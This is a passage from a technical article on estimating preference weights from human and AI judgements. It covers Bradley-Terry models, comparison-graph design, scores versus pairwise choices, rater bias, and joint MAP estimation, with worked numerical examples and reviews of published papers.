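With a prior, setting β = 1 is no longer just a convention, because the value of β affects the predicted choice probabilities. If the learner in the example assumes β = 2 and keeps the same prior, the MAP estimate of d is 0.60 and the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.77, compared with 0.71 at β = 1.

### Why near-certain choices teach little

The factor p(1 − p) in the Hessian is the information one comparison gives about d when β = 1. It is largest at p = 0.5 and falls quickly as the choice becomes more predictable. The last column of this table gives the number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.5, using the large-sample approximation.

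| True d | Probability of choosing A | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 602 |

At d = 5 people choose the worse answer once in about 149 comparisons, and at d = 6 once in about 404. A learner can distinguish these cases only by how often the mistakes occur, and a few dozen comparisons will often contain none. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore suggest leaving obvious pairs out of an experiment.

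That advice applies to estimating the gap between two particular options. The information about a feature's weight is p(1 − p) times the square of the feature difference. If there is only one feature and the experimenter can vary it freely, this product is largest when people choose the better option about 92 percent of the time. Pairs that are almost identical are uninformative too, because raters choose between them almost at random whatever the weight is.

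### Which pairs were compared

With many options, precision also depends on how the comparisons connect them. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse K options with separate worths and n comparisons of pairs fixed in advance. Their results use the Laplacian of the comparison graph:

L = (1/n) Σ x xᵀ

where x has a 1 for one option in the pair, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. This is the Hessian without the weights p(1 − p), divided by n.

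Their simplest result is about the differences in worth between options that were compared. The mean squared error of these differences, averaged over the comparisons, is proportional to K/n, the number of parameters over the number of comparisons. This holds for any connected graph, but the total squared error of the worths depends on which graph is used. Its upper bound is proportional to K/(gn), where g, the spectral gap, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. The gap is small if cutting a few links would split the graph into large pieces. It can't exceed 2/(K − 1), so the bound is at best of order K²/n. No estimator can improve on that rate, and the MLE achieves it on well-connected graphs.

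| Pairs compared | Total squared error of the worths |
|---|---|
| Every pair | order K²/n |
| One hub against every other option (star) | order K²/n |
| Each option against the next in a chain | between K³/n and K⁴/n |
| Two fully compared halves joined by one pair | between K³/n and K⁴/n |

These are worst-case rates. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, errors were also largest for the chain and the two joined halves, and smallest for the star and the complete graph.

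Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the comparisons as an electrical circuit in which each option is a junction and each compared pair is a wire. The conductance of a wire is the number of comparisons multiplied by p(1 − p). For large, sufficiently well-connected graphs, they prove that the variance of an estimated difference approaches the resistance between the two junctions. The running example has a single wire with conductance 1.6, so the resistance is 1/1.6 = 0.625, and its square root is the standard error of 0.79 from before.

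With 11 options of nearly equal worth and 1,000 comparisons, each of the ten links in a chain gets 100 comparisons and has a resistance of 0.04. Resistances in series add, so the resistance between the two ends of the chain is 0.4, which gives a standard error of 0.63 for the estimated difference between them. In a star, any two outer options are two links apart, and the standard error is 0.28. Spreading the comparisons over all 55 pairs reduces it to 0.20.

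The ranking of designs can reverse when the worths are spread out. Suppose the 11 options are spaced one unit apart, from 0 to 10. Neighbours in the chain are still fairly close, so the standard error for the difference between best and worst rises only to about 0.71. In a star with the middle option as its hub, the best and worst options are each compared only with an option 5 units away. The large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 1.7 for the same difference. That figure is optimistic, because each of these two pairs has about an even chance of producing 100 identical results, in which case there is no finite MLE. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise comparing neighbours when the likely order is known, as with images compressed to different degrees. Their advice is consistent with the theory, because the rates in the table treat the range of worths as fixed, and the constants depend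 on that range.

### The cost of a wide range

Those constants can be enormous. Shah and colleagues assume that no worth is further than some bound B from zero, and they show that the worst-case error becomes infinite if B can be arbitrarily large. An earlier paper from the same group gives explicit numbers for the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 1, the upper bound of Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, on the average squared error of the compared differences is

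1.37 × (e^B + e^(−B))⁴ × K/n

The factor in brackets, raised to the fourth power, is about 91 at B = 1, 3,200 at B = 2 and 164,000 at B = 3. It comes from the least informative comparison the assumptions allow, which is between two options at opposite ends of the range. These options differ by 2B, so comparing them has information 1/(e^B + e^(−B))², and the bound contains the inverse square of that quantity.

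With only two options that differ by 2B, the large-sample variance of the estimate is (e^B + e^(−B))²/n. This grows exponentially in B, but with half the exponent of the upper bound. The corresponding lower bound in the 2014 paper is 0.001 × K/n, which has no exponential factor. For wide ranges, the two bounds are therefore too far apart to determine the worst-case error. The chain example shows that a suitable choice of pairs can avoid much of the increase in error.

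Recent theory has clarified the role of the graph more than that of the range. *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) explains that a bounded range helps in proofs because it keeps the probability of every outcome away from 0 and 1. Han and colleagues, whose paper on comparison graphs appeared in October 2026, make the same assumption but remark that the range could grow slowly with the number of options. For randomly chosen pairs, the leading term of their error bound contains e^κ, where κ is the distance between the best and worst options. Since κ is at most 2B, squaring that term gives the same exponential growth as the 2014 bound.

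How much this matters depends on how the estimates are used. If the true difference in worth between two answers is 5 and the learner estimates 7, it will predict that people choose the better one with probability 0.999 instead of 0.993, a difference that few people would notice. But if someone uses the estimated difference itself, for instance to decide whether a better answer justifies a higher price, the number they rely on is too high by 2.

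## Numerical rewards and how they compare with choices as evidence

Numerical scores are mathematically simpler than choices because, if their noise is normally distributed, the learner can calculate the estimate and its uncertainty exactly, without the step-by-step search that choices require. But the noise in people's scores is not normally distributed. Whether a score is better evidence than a choice also depends on how noisy each one is.

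### Scores and least squares

Suppose the learner has a score r for each of several options with features a. Each score is normal around ⟨a, θ⟩ with variance σ², so its likelihood is proportional to exp(−(r − ⟨a, θ⟩)² / (2σ²)). Taking minus the logarithm and adding up over the scores gives

NLL(θ) = Σ (r − ⟨a, θ⟩)² / (2σ²) + constant

The MLE therefore minimises the sum of squared errors, which is ordinary least squares. With the normal prior of variance τ² from the previous section, the MAP estimate minimises

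Σ (r − ⟨a, θ⟩)² + (σ²/τ²) ‖θ‖²

Statisticians call this ridge regression. Setting the gradient to zero gives a system of linear equations, whose solution is

θ̂ = [Σ a aᵀ + (σ²/τ²) I]⁻¹ Σ r a

where I is the identity matrix. The noise level σ has no effect on the MLE, but it does affect the MAP estimate, because noisier scores leave the estimate closer to the prior mean.

The posterior is exactly normal, because its logarithm is quadratic in θ. Its mean is θ̂ and its covariance is

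[Σ a aᵀ / σ² + I / τ²]⁻¹

With comparisons, the normal shape was only an approximation. The covariance here does not depend on the scores, so a learner that knows σ can calculate how precise its estimate will be before collecting any scores. Each new score adds a aᵀ/σ² to the matrix in brackets.

In the running example, the user scored each answer four times with σ = 1, and A's mean score was 0.5 higher. Each mean has variance 1/4, so their difference has variance 1/2, which is an information of 2. The scores alone give d = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.71. The prior on d has mean 0 and an information of 1, so the MAP estimate is the weighted average

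(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (2 + 1) = 0.33

with a posterior standard deviation of 0.58. The ten comparisons gave 0.90 with almost the same standard deviation, so the two sources are about equally precise here. Without the prior, their estimates differ by 0.89, which is less than one standard error of that difference.

Unlike choices, scores also determine the level and scale of the worths. The spread of repeated scores for the same answer gives an estimate of σ.

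### How people's scores depart from the model

People's scoring errors are often neither independent nor normal. Some raters are generous and others are strict. If one rater scores A, another scores B, and raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 1, the offsets add an error with a standard deviation of 1.41 to the difference between the scores. Having the same two raters repeat their scores does not reduce this error. The offset cancels only if the same person scores both answers. Raters also use the scale differently. One may spread answers from 1 to 10 while another gives almost everything a 7 or an 8. Shah and colleagues add that a rater's bias can change over time. Someone who becomes stricter during a session will undervalue later answers. These effects make errors correlated, so the covariance formula overstates how precise the estimate is.

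Scales are also coarse and bounded. On a five-point scale, a good answer and a superb one may both get a 5, and least squares will then underestimate the difference between them. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a paper on marking learners' spoken language, describes a similar problem with AI raters, whose scores are coarsely binned and often tied. It also gives a reliability of only 0.371 for a single human rater. If reliability means the share of score variance that reflects real differences between speakers, the noise has a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of the speakers' true abilities.

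The usual repair for differences between raters is to give each rater r an offset b_r and a stretch c_r:

R = b_r + c_r ⟨a, θ⟩ + η

A quicker method is to subtract each rater's mean score and divide by that rater's standard deviation, but this penalises answers whose rater happened to see mostly good ones. Fitting all the parameters together avoids this problem if the raters' sets of answers overlap, but the scores then no longer determine the level or scale of the worths. Expected scores stay the same if we add 5 to every worth and subtract 5c_r from each rater r's offset, or if we double every worth and halve every stretch. The analyst therefore has to set the level and scale by a convention or a prior, such as assuming that the average rater has an offset of 0 and a stretch of 1.

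For coarse and bounded scales, statisticians use ordinal models. The rater forms a noisy impression of the answer and reports the category it falls into, with thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … between the categories:

P(score ≤ k) = Φ((t_k − worth) / σ)

The thresholds need not be equally spaced, so the step from 4 to 5 can be larger than the step from 3 to 4. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use the two-category version for thumbs-up ratings:

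P(thumbs up) = Φ(β₀ × (worth − t))

This is Thurstone's model with one option replaced by a fixed standard, t. Goldberger and Rudi point out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, and their model treats uncertainty about the threshold as part of the noise. Ordinal models have no closed-form solution, and as with comparisons, unanimous data can be a problem. If everyone gives an answer the top mark, its worth has no finite MLE.

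### Information per judgement

Fisher information puts scores and comparisons in the same units. One comparison of A and B carries information β²p(1 − p) about d, which is β²/4 when the answers are nearly equal. Scoring each answer once gives a difference with variance 2σ², and so an information of 1/(2σ²) from two judgements. That is 1/(4σ²) per score. Near a tie, comparisons therefore give more information per judgement if

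βσ > 1

In the running example, β and σ are both 1, so a score and a comparison are equally informative near a tie. If the user's scores had σ = 2, four of them would be as informative as one such comparison.

As the difference d between two answers grows, a comparison provides less information about d, but a score provides just as much until the answers reach the end of the scale. The last column below shows how large βσ must be for comparisons to remain the better option.

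| βd | Share of a comparison's information that remains | βσ at which comparisons and scores are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 79% | 1.13 |
| 2 | 42% | 1.54 |
| 3 | 18% | 2.35 |
| 5 | 3% | 6.13 |

Comparisons are therefore best for separating close answers and scores for coarse sorting. Goldberger and Rudi use this difference to decide which to collect.

The break-even point also depends on the number of options. Suppose K options are nearly equal, and the learner spreads its judgements evenly over the options (for scores) or over all pairs (for comparisons). Comparisons then give more precise estimates of the differences if βσ exceeds √(2(K − 1)/K). This threshold is 1 for two options, 1.34 for ten, and close to 1.41 for very many. It rises with K because a score for A helps to estimate the difference between A and every other option, while a comparison of A with B mostly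 helps to estimate the difference between those two.

The results above are per judgement, but a rater has to read two answers to compare them and only one to give a score. If reading takes most of the time, it is fairer to set one comparison against two scores. For two nearly equal answers, the comparison is then more informative only if βσ exceeds 1.41.

### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and colleagues measured the noise of both formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their 2014 paper reports seven tasks, each with 100 workers randomly assigned to one of two versions. One version asked for numbers, such as the distance in miles between two cities. The other presented the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer.

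To measure errors the same way, they converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those they counted how often workers disagreed.

The most striking result in 2014 was for city distances, where workers had an error rate of 17 percent when comparing and 46 percent when scoring. That gap nearly disappeared when Shah and colleagues revised their figures for the version published in 2016. Each cell of the table lists the comparison result, followed by the scoring result.

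| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2016 | Median time, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Product taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
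| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

In the revised figures, comparing still produced fewer errors than scoring on six of the seven tasks, but the gap was large only for circles and piano notes. In these perceptual tasks, people can see or hear a difference without being able to put a number on it. Scoring did slightly better on taglines, the task most like judging a piece of writing.

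Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The distance task had sixteen questions, so if each question appeared in one pair, about 50 workers made eight comparisons each. An error rate based on 400 comparisons has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a gap of three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

Workers spent less time per question when comparing, finishing the comparison version in 44 to 73 percent of the time the scoring version took. But if each question appeared in only one pair, they also gave half as many answers, so each comparison took about as long as a score or somewhat longer.

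### The data processing inequality

One argument that scores are always at least as good as comparisons relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot add information about the quantity of interest. Putting scores in order turns them into comparisons, so those comparisons should never be more informative than the scores they came from.

Converting scores into comparisons loses information. If two scores have independent normal errors, their order alone preserves 2/π, or about 64 percent, of their information about d when the answers are nearly equal, and less when they are further apart.

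But the theorem does not apply to comparisons that people make directly, because these are new data with their own errors. When people judged the areas of circles, their direct comparisons were wrong about a third as often as comparisons converted from their scores. The two error rates would be equal if people compared circles by estimating each area and then checking which number was larger. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not make comparisons by scoring each item first.

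In *Pair2Score*, by contrast, Hallaç and Oğul (2026) derived comparisons from scores. They trained a language model to mark essays for grammar, vocabulary and syntax. In eight variants, they first trained it on pairs of essays, using the marks to decide which essay was better. Averaged over five test sets, 20 of the 24 results were worse than training on the marks alone. Picking the best variant separately for each trait and test set gave an average gain of 0.012 in kappa, a measure of agreement that was between 0.61 and 0.68 without the extra training. Choosing the best of eight after seeing the results would produce some gain even if the pairs were useless. Training on pairs could still help a model learn more efficiently, but the comparisons add no information about the essays beyond what the marks contain.

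### Worst-case error

Lower noise per judgement does not guarantee better estimates, because each comparison yields only one of two results. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the formats by their minimax risk, which is the expected squared error of the best estimator in the case that is worst for it. They assumed normal noise, with standard deviation σ_c for a score and σ_o for the perceived difference in a comparison. They also assumed that all worths lie within B of zero and that the n judgements are numerous and spread evenly over the K options or over all pairs. The 2014 results for the average squared error per option are

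scores: σ_c² K/n

comparisons: between 0.0008 κ σ_o² K/n and (5/κ²) σ_o² K/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]. Both errors are proportional to K/n. Apart from constant factors, the better format therefore depends on the noise levels and the range of worths, not on how many options there are or how many judgements the learner can afford. This means that a small pilot can guide the design of a large study.

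The bounds are too loose to settle real cases. With B = 1 and σ_o = 1, comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if σ_c is above about 100, and scores only if it is below about 0.004. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact boundary would require tighter constants. They also conjecture that the error from comparisons depends on n, K and the choice of pairs in the same way as the error from numerical scores for differences. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later improved the lower bounds and proved one direction of this conjecture.

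In the large-sample calculation, with many nearly equal options and normal noise, comparisons give better estimates per judgement than scores if σ_o is less than about 1.13σ_c. The 2016 paper infers from the error rates that σ_o is typically less than √2σ_c (about 1.41σ_c), which is the noise in the difference between two scores. If σ_o is between these two thresholds, direct comparisons are less error-prone than converted scores but still give worse estimates of the worths per judgement.

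Shah and colleagues also fitted both models to data from five randomly chosen workers at a time and repeated this 100 times.

| Task | Squared error, comparing / scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 / 0.350 | 0.277 / 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 / 0.330 | 0.547 / 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 / 0.508 | 0.513 / 0.304 |

Kendall's tau measures how well the estimated order matches the true one, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Comparisons gave the better order on all three tasks and the smaller squared error on two. The distance result is doubtful, however. A tau of 0.085 means about 46 percent of pairs are in the wrong order. That fits the error rate for scores in the 2014 paper but is hard to reconcile with the revised rate of 20 percent. The 2016 paper repeats the 2014 estimates unchanged.

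The practical advice in the 2014 paper is to try both formats on a few questions with known answers and measure the noise. Goldberger and Rudi give a formula that converts such a result into a model parameter. If worths are normal with variance s and people choose A over B with probability Φ(β₁d), a comparison of two random items agrees with their true order with probability

1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(β₁√(2s) / √(1 + 2sβ₁²))

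With s = 1, an agreement rate of 75 percent means β₁ is 0.71. Matters of taste have no correct answers to check against, so the analyst has to rely on how well raters agree with each other or with their own earlier judgments.

### Later evidence from human raters

Recent studies with people mostly find that comparisons are more consistent than ratings, but the studies are small. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings using both methods under matched conditions. The experts agreed with each other more when comparing in 14 or 15 of the 15 combinations of painting category and criterion (the paper gives both counts). The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for colouring, which fits the paper's explanation that comparing helps most when the criterion is vague.

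*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also tested five raters. Using comparisons instead of ratings increased some raters' agreement with the rest of the group and reduced it for others. Comparisons were much faster than ratings, taking 14 seconds rather than 25 for abstract art and 8 rather than 29 for representational art. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), however, the eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing captions than at rating them. The paper attributes this to reading, which took up much of the time and roughly doubled when there were two captions. Long AI answers are probably more like captions than paintings in this respect.

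Numerical scores and choices often produce similar orderings. For one dataset, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores and Bradley-Terry worths fitted to human comparisons. Larger tests are expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that repeating its consistency checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

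### Evidence from AI raters

AI raters are cheaper to test, and several papers have found that their scores and choices disagree. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that an answer with a lower score can win the direct comparison, and that choices can form cycles. Noise alone would produce some of both. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older, small OpenAI models scored the answers in each pair only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on average, out of 10. The models still picked winners when they had to choose, but the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question. The softmax model predicts such changes for answers of nearly equal worth. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise finds that inconsistency depends on the gap between the items, and argues that the pairs that cause most of it often matter least for recovering the ranking.

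Bias is a more serious problem, because the calculations above assume that scores and comparisons are noisy measurements of the same worths. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) finds that comparisons by AI raters amplify unimportant differences, such as tone, while scores for single answers can miss subtle differences. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) gives an example from models that judge recorded speech. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip barely changed one model's score for it, but in direct comparisons the model's preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The other models showed mixed effects or many ties. The first model's comparisons are far more consistent than chance, so they look excellent by the measure of βσ, but a learner that fitted them would put a large negative weight on silence. More comparisons from the same model would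 only make the learner more certain of that weight.

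## MAP estimation from choices and rewards together

Because the models treat scores and choices as independent once θ is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | scores, choices) ∝ P(scores | θ) × P(choices | θ) × P(θ)

The joint MAP estimate is the θ that minimises minus the logarithm of this product.

### The joint loss

For each comparison, let a⁺ be the features of the chosen option and a⁻ those of the rejected one. With a normal prior of variance τ² on each weight, the learner minimises

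loss(θ) = Σ (r − ⟨a, θ⟩)² / (2σ²) + Σ ln[1 + exp(−β⟨a⁺ − a⁻, θ⟩)] + ‖θ‖² / (2τ²)

The squared errors are summed over the scores, and the logarithms over the comparisons. σ and β determine the weight of a score relative to a comparison, so nobody has to choose it separately. But the learner must know or estimate both parameters.

The loss contains no term for how the options were selected. An online learner uses earlier data to pick the next answer to score. Given those data, the pick does not depend on θ, so its probability is constant in θ and can be left out. The same holds for the stored comparisons if whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about θ. But if a company sent raters only its best answers, an answer's presence in the file would be evidence that it is good, and this loss would ignore that evidence.

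In the running example, raters chose A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and the user's mean score for A was 0.5 higher, with variance 1/2. Both answers have the same prior and the same number of scores, so the difference d can be estimated separately from the overall level:

loss(d) = (d − 0.5)² + 8 ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 2 ln(1 + exp(d)) + d²/2

Setting the slope to zero gives

2(d − 0.5) − (8 − 10p) + d = 0

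where p is the predicted probability of choosing A. The solution is d = 0.74. The curvature there is 5.2, so the posterior standard deviation is about 0.44, compared with 0.57 for the choices alone and 0.58 for the scores alone.

The joint estimate is higher than 0.62, the average of the separate estimates of 0.90 and 0.33. The prior pulls each separate estimate towards zero, so averaging them counts the prior twice, while the joint loss counts it only once.

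### Raters with their own tastes

This calculation assumes that the raters and the user value the answers identically. In the rater model of Agnihotri and colleagues, raters choose by their own ϑ, which varies around the user's θ with variance 1/λ². The learner estimates both:

loss(θ, ϑ) = Σ (r − ⟨a, θ⟩)² / (2σ²) + Σ ln[1 + exp(−β⟨a⁺ − a⁻, ϑ⟩)] + (λ²/2) ‖θ − ϑ‖² + ½ (θ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (θ − μ₀)

Here μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the prior on θ. The scores now directly affect only θ, and the choices directly affect only ϑ. The third term pulls θ and ϑ toward each other, with a strength proportional to λ².

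Two details in the paper's formulas can cause errors in an implementation. The published loss omits σ², which is correct only if σ = 1 or if worth is measured in units of σ, with β, λ and the prior rescaled to match. If the scores in the example had σ = 2, the estimate under shared tastes would be 0.84, but omitting σ² would give 0.74. The published choice term also has a minus sign in front of an unbracketed sum, and a later formula adds brackets that give the logarithm the wrong sign. With that sign, the learner could lower the loss by raising the worths of both answers, whichever one the rater chose. The paper's appendix has the correct sign.

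Suppose λ² = 2 in the example. The raters' own difference in worth, d_r, then has a standard deviation of 1 around the user's d, and the spring term is (d − d_r)²/2. The two slopes are zero when

4d = 1 + d_r and 10p + d_r − d = 8

where p is now calculated from d_r. The solution is d = 0.52 and d_r = 1.07. The table shows other values of λ².

| λ² | Raters' difference d_r | User's difference d | Standard deviation of d |
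|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (shared tastes) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0 (choices ignored) | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The rater model also limits how much the comparisons can contribute. If the raters made a million comparisons and still chose A 80 percent of the time, those comparisons would establish that d_r is 1.39, but with λ² = 2 the learner's estimate of d would rise only to 0.60. Under shared tastes it would rise to 1.39. The comparisons can supply at most λ²/2 of information about d. Here that is 1, the same amount the user would provide by scoring each answer twice. As the user gives more scores, the scores eventually outweigh the comparisons.

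The limit applies to a group that shares one ϑ. If the ten comparisons came from ten raters, each with an independent ϑ, their tastes would partly cancel out. Minimising the loss over d and all ten raters' differences gives d = 0.70.

Such cases also show a weakness of joint MAP estimation. The goal is to estimate d rather than each rater's taste, so averaging over the possible tastes would work better than picking the most probable value of each. With ten raters, averaging raises the estimate of d to about 0.75, but with one shared ϑ the increase is only from 0.52 to 0.53. Picking single values does the most harm when there are many raters and each contributes very little data.

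Another limit of the rater model is that it centres ϑ on θ, and so assumes that raters' tastes match the user's on average. If most raters like long answers and the user does not, the model can represent this only as a chance deviation of ϑ from θ. The model also gives every weight the same variance, 1/λ², so the meaning of λ depends on the units of the features. If two options' features differ by x, raters and user disagree about the difference in worth with variance ‖x‖²/λ². If length were recorded in characters instead of pages, the same λ would therefore imply much larger disagreements about length.

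### Convexity for a fixed β

For fixed β, σ and λ > 0, the joint loss has exactly one minimum. If θ moves in direction v and ϑ in direction w, the curvature is

Σ ⟨a, v⟩²/σ² + β² Σ p(1 − p) ⟨a⁺ − a⁻, w⟩² + λ² ‖v − w‖² + vᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ v

No term can be negative. The prior term is zero only if v = 0, and when v = 0, the spring term is zero only if w = 0. The curvature is therefore positive in every direction, so either gradient descent or Newton's method with shortened steps will find the minimum.

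This no longer holds if the learner also fits β. The choices depend on the product of β and the difference in worth, so β = 1 with d = 1.39 fits the ten comparisons just as well as β = 4 with d = 0.35. At the midpoint, β = 2.5 and d = 0.87, the model predicts that raters choose A 90 percent of the time, which fits worse. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at both ends, which cannot happen with a convex function.

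Even with scores included, the loss is not jointly convex in d and β. At d = 0 the loss is flat in β, but its slope in d still changes with β, and a convex function cannot have both properties. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore estimate β separately and then treat it as known. Alternatively, since the problem is convex for fixed β, one can solve it for each value on a grid of β and keep the value with the lowest loss.

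### Estimating β from scores

Scores supply the scale that choices leave open, so they make it possible to estimate β. If the learner knew from scores that d = 0.5, then 8 choices of A out of 10 would imply

β = ln 4 / 0.5 = 2.77

The raters would then be fairly consistent and have a mild preference. Ten comparisons are not enough to establish this, because the standard error of β is about 1.6 even when d is known exactly.

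The user's eight scores leave d very uncertain. If the learner fits β and d together, with no prior on β and shared tastes, it gets β = 4.16 and d = 0.33, the same d as when it ignored the choices. For any positive d, some β reproduces the 80 percent exactly, so the comparisons determine β for a given d but add no information about the size of d.

More answers solve this problem. With K answers, well-linked comparisons determine K − 1 differences multiplied by β, and scores determine the K − 1 differences themselves. There are then 2(K − 1) measured quantities for K unknowns, which are the K − 1 differences and β. These numbers are equal for two answers, but ten answers give eight extra quantities, which improve the estimates and provide a check on whether one β fits all the pairs. If the raters never disagree with the order of the scores, however, β has no finite estimate unless it has a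 prior.

Agnihotri and colleagues describe two ways to estimate β from the stored comparisons alone. One maximises the likelihood of the comparisons. The other sets β = c/H, where H is the entropy of the distribution of options in the dataset (a measure of how evenly they occur) and c is a constant the analyst has to choose. In both cases the scale has to come from something other than the comparisons, such as the prior or c. Scores would be a better source if they came from the people who made the comparisons, or from people who use the same units.

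λ is harder to estimate. If the learner adds it to the joint MAP problem, the answer is always that the raters are perfect. The probability density of ϑ at the point ϑ = θ is proportional to λ raised to the number of features, so the learner can set ϑ = θ and increase the posterior density without limit by raising λ. To avoid this, it has to average over ϑ or put a prior on λ that falls off fast enough. A group with one shared ϑ provides little evidence about λ in any case. With four features, there would be only four differences to estimate it from, even if the learner knew θ and ϑ exactly.

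Economists have long handled a similar problem with two sources of choices. A survey might ask commuters which of two hypothetical train services they would take (stated preferences), while ticket records show which services they took (revealed preferences). Around 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa helped develop methods for pooling such data. Both sources share the same weights, but each has its own β. Suppose the survey alone gives weights of −0.06 per minute and −0.20 per dollar, and the ticket records alone give −0.03 and −0.10. Both imply that a minute is worth 30 cents, but people are twice as consistent in the survey. The analyst can set β = 1 for the ticket records and estimate a β of 2 for the survey. If the two sets of weights were not proportional, no single relative β would reconcile them, and the assumption of shared tastes would be in doubt.

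### Linking groups that nobody compared

Joint estimation is especially useful when raters can compare options only within separate groups. For *LEHA-CVQAD*, Gushchin, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) collected about 1.8 million comparisons of compressed video clips. The clips were grouped by which of 59 source videos they came from, and people compared only clips in the same group, because it makes little sense to ask whether a compressed football match looks better than a compressed cartoon. Each group's quality scale therefore had its own arbitrary zero. To link the scales, Gushchin and colleagues had 1,496 people give scores from 0 to 20 to the best, middle and worst clips from each group, along with the uncompressed original.

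They combined the two sources by adapting a method that María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published in 2020, replacing Thurstone's normal noise with the Bradley-Terry model. The new version fixes the scale so that viewers prefer the better of two clips 75 percent of the time when the clips differ by one unit of quality, which corresponds to β = ln 3, or about 1.10. It assumes that perceived quality is a linear function of the rating, a × rating + b, and estimates a and b together with the quality of every clip. Estimating a with β fixed is the same problem as estimating β from scores, expressed in different units. The scored clips put all the groups on one scale, and the comparisons place the unscored clips relative to the scored ones.

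Like the loss of Agnihotri and colleagues, the published formula needs care. The density for the ratings has a in the denominator, but the conversion from quality to ratings requires it in the numerator. As published, the likelihood would grow without limit as a approached zero. Gushchin and colleagues report that the combined scale correlates strongly with the scale from comparisons alone. This only weakly supports the method, because the combined scale was fitted to the same comparisons.

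### When rankings reveal only the order

Some joint models make different assumptions about what a ranking reveals. Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, were interested in grant panels, where reviewers score every proposal and then privately rank their favourites. They treat a score from 0 to M as the number of successes in M trials, which gives a binomial distribution whose mean reflects the proposal's quality. For rankings they use the Mallows model:

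P(ranking) ∝ exp(−γ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

Here γ measures how strongly the reviewers agree, and the correct order is the order of the qualities behind the scores. Pearce and Erosheva prove that scores and rankings together identify all the parameters and that the MLE converges to the true values as the number of reviewers grows.

Under the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking depends on the order of the qualities but not on how far apart they are. With two answers, 8 choices of A out of 10 give γ = ln 4 whether A is slightly better or much better. If the scores also favour A, adding the choices leaves the MLE of both qualities unchanged. In the softmax model, the 80 percent choice rate is evidence about the size of the difference. The Mallows model is safer if the frequency of disagreement depends little on the size of the gap, but it wastes information if the softmax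 is roughly right.

The binomial distribution suits bounded scales because its spread shrinks near both ends, but it has no separate noise parameter. On a scale from 0 to 10, scores for a proposal with an expected score of 5 must have a standard deviation of 1.58, however closely the reviewers agree.

### Weighting the sources by hand

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combine choices and scores from AI judges to rank language models. They add an explicit weight ω between 0 and 1:

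joint likelihood = P(choices | θ)^ω × P(scores | θ)^(1 − ω)

They use ω = 0.5 in their experiments and note that the choice of ω matters. Bayes' rule has no such weight. Setting ω = 0.5 takes the square root of the ordinary joint likelihood, which leaves the MLE unchanged but halves the influence of the data relative to the prior. In the running example, this lowers the joint estimate from 0.74 to 0.62. The estimate would be 0.39 with ω = 0.1 and 0.84 with ω = 0.9.

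A weight can still be useful when the likelihoods are wrong. If thousands of comparisons share errors, treating them as independent gives them far too much influence, which a small ω reduces. But ω reduces the influence of every comparison by the same factor, so enough comparisons can still overwhelm the scores. The rater model of Agnihotri and colleagues caps the comparisons' total influence, which is more suitable when they come from a group whose tastes differ from the user's.

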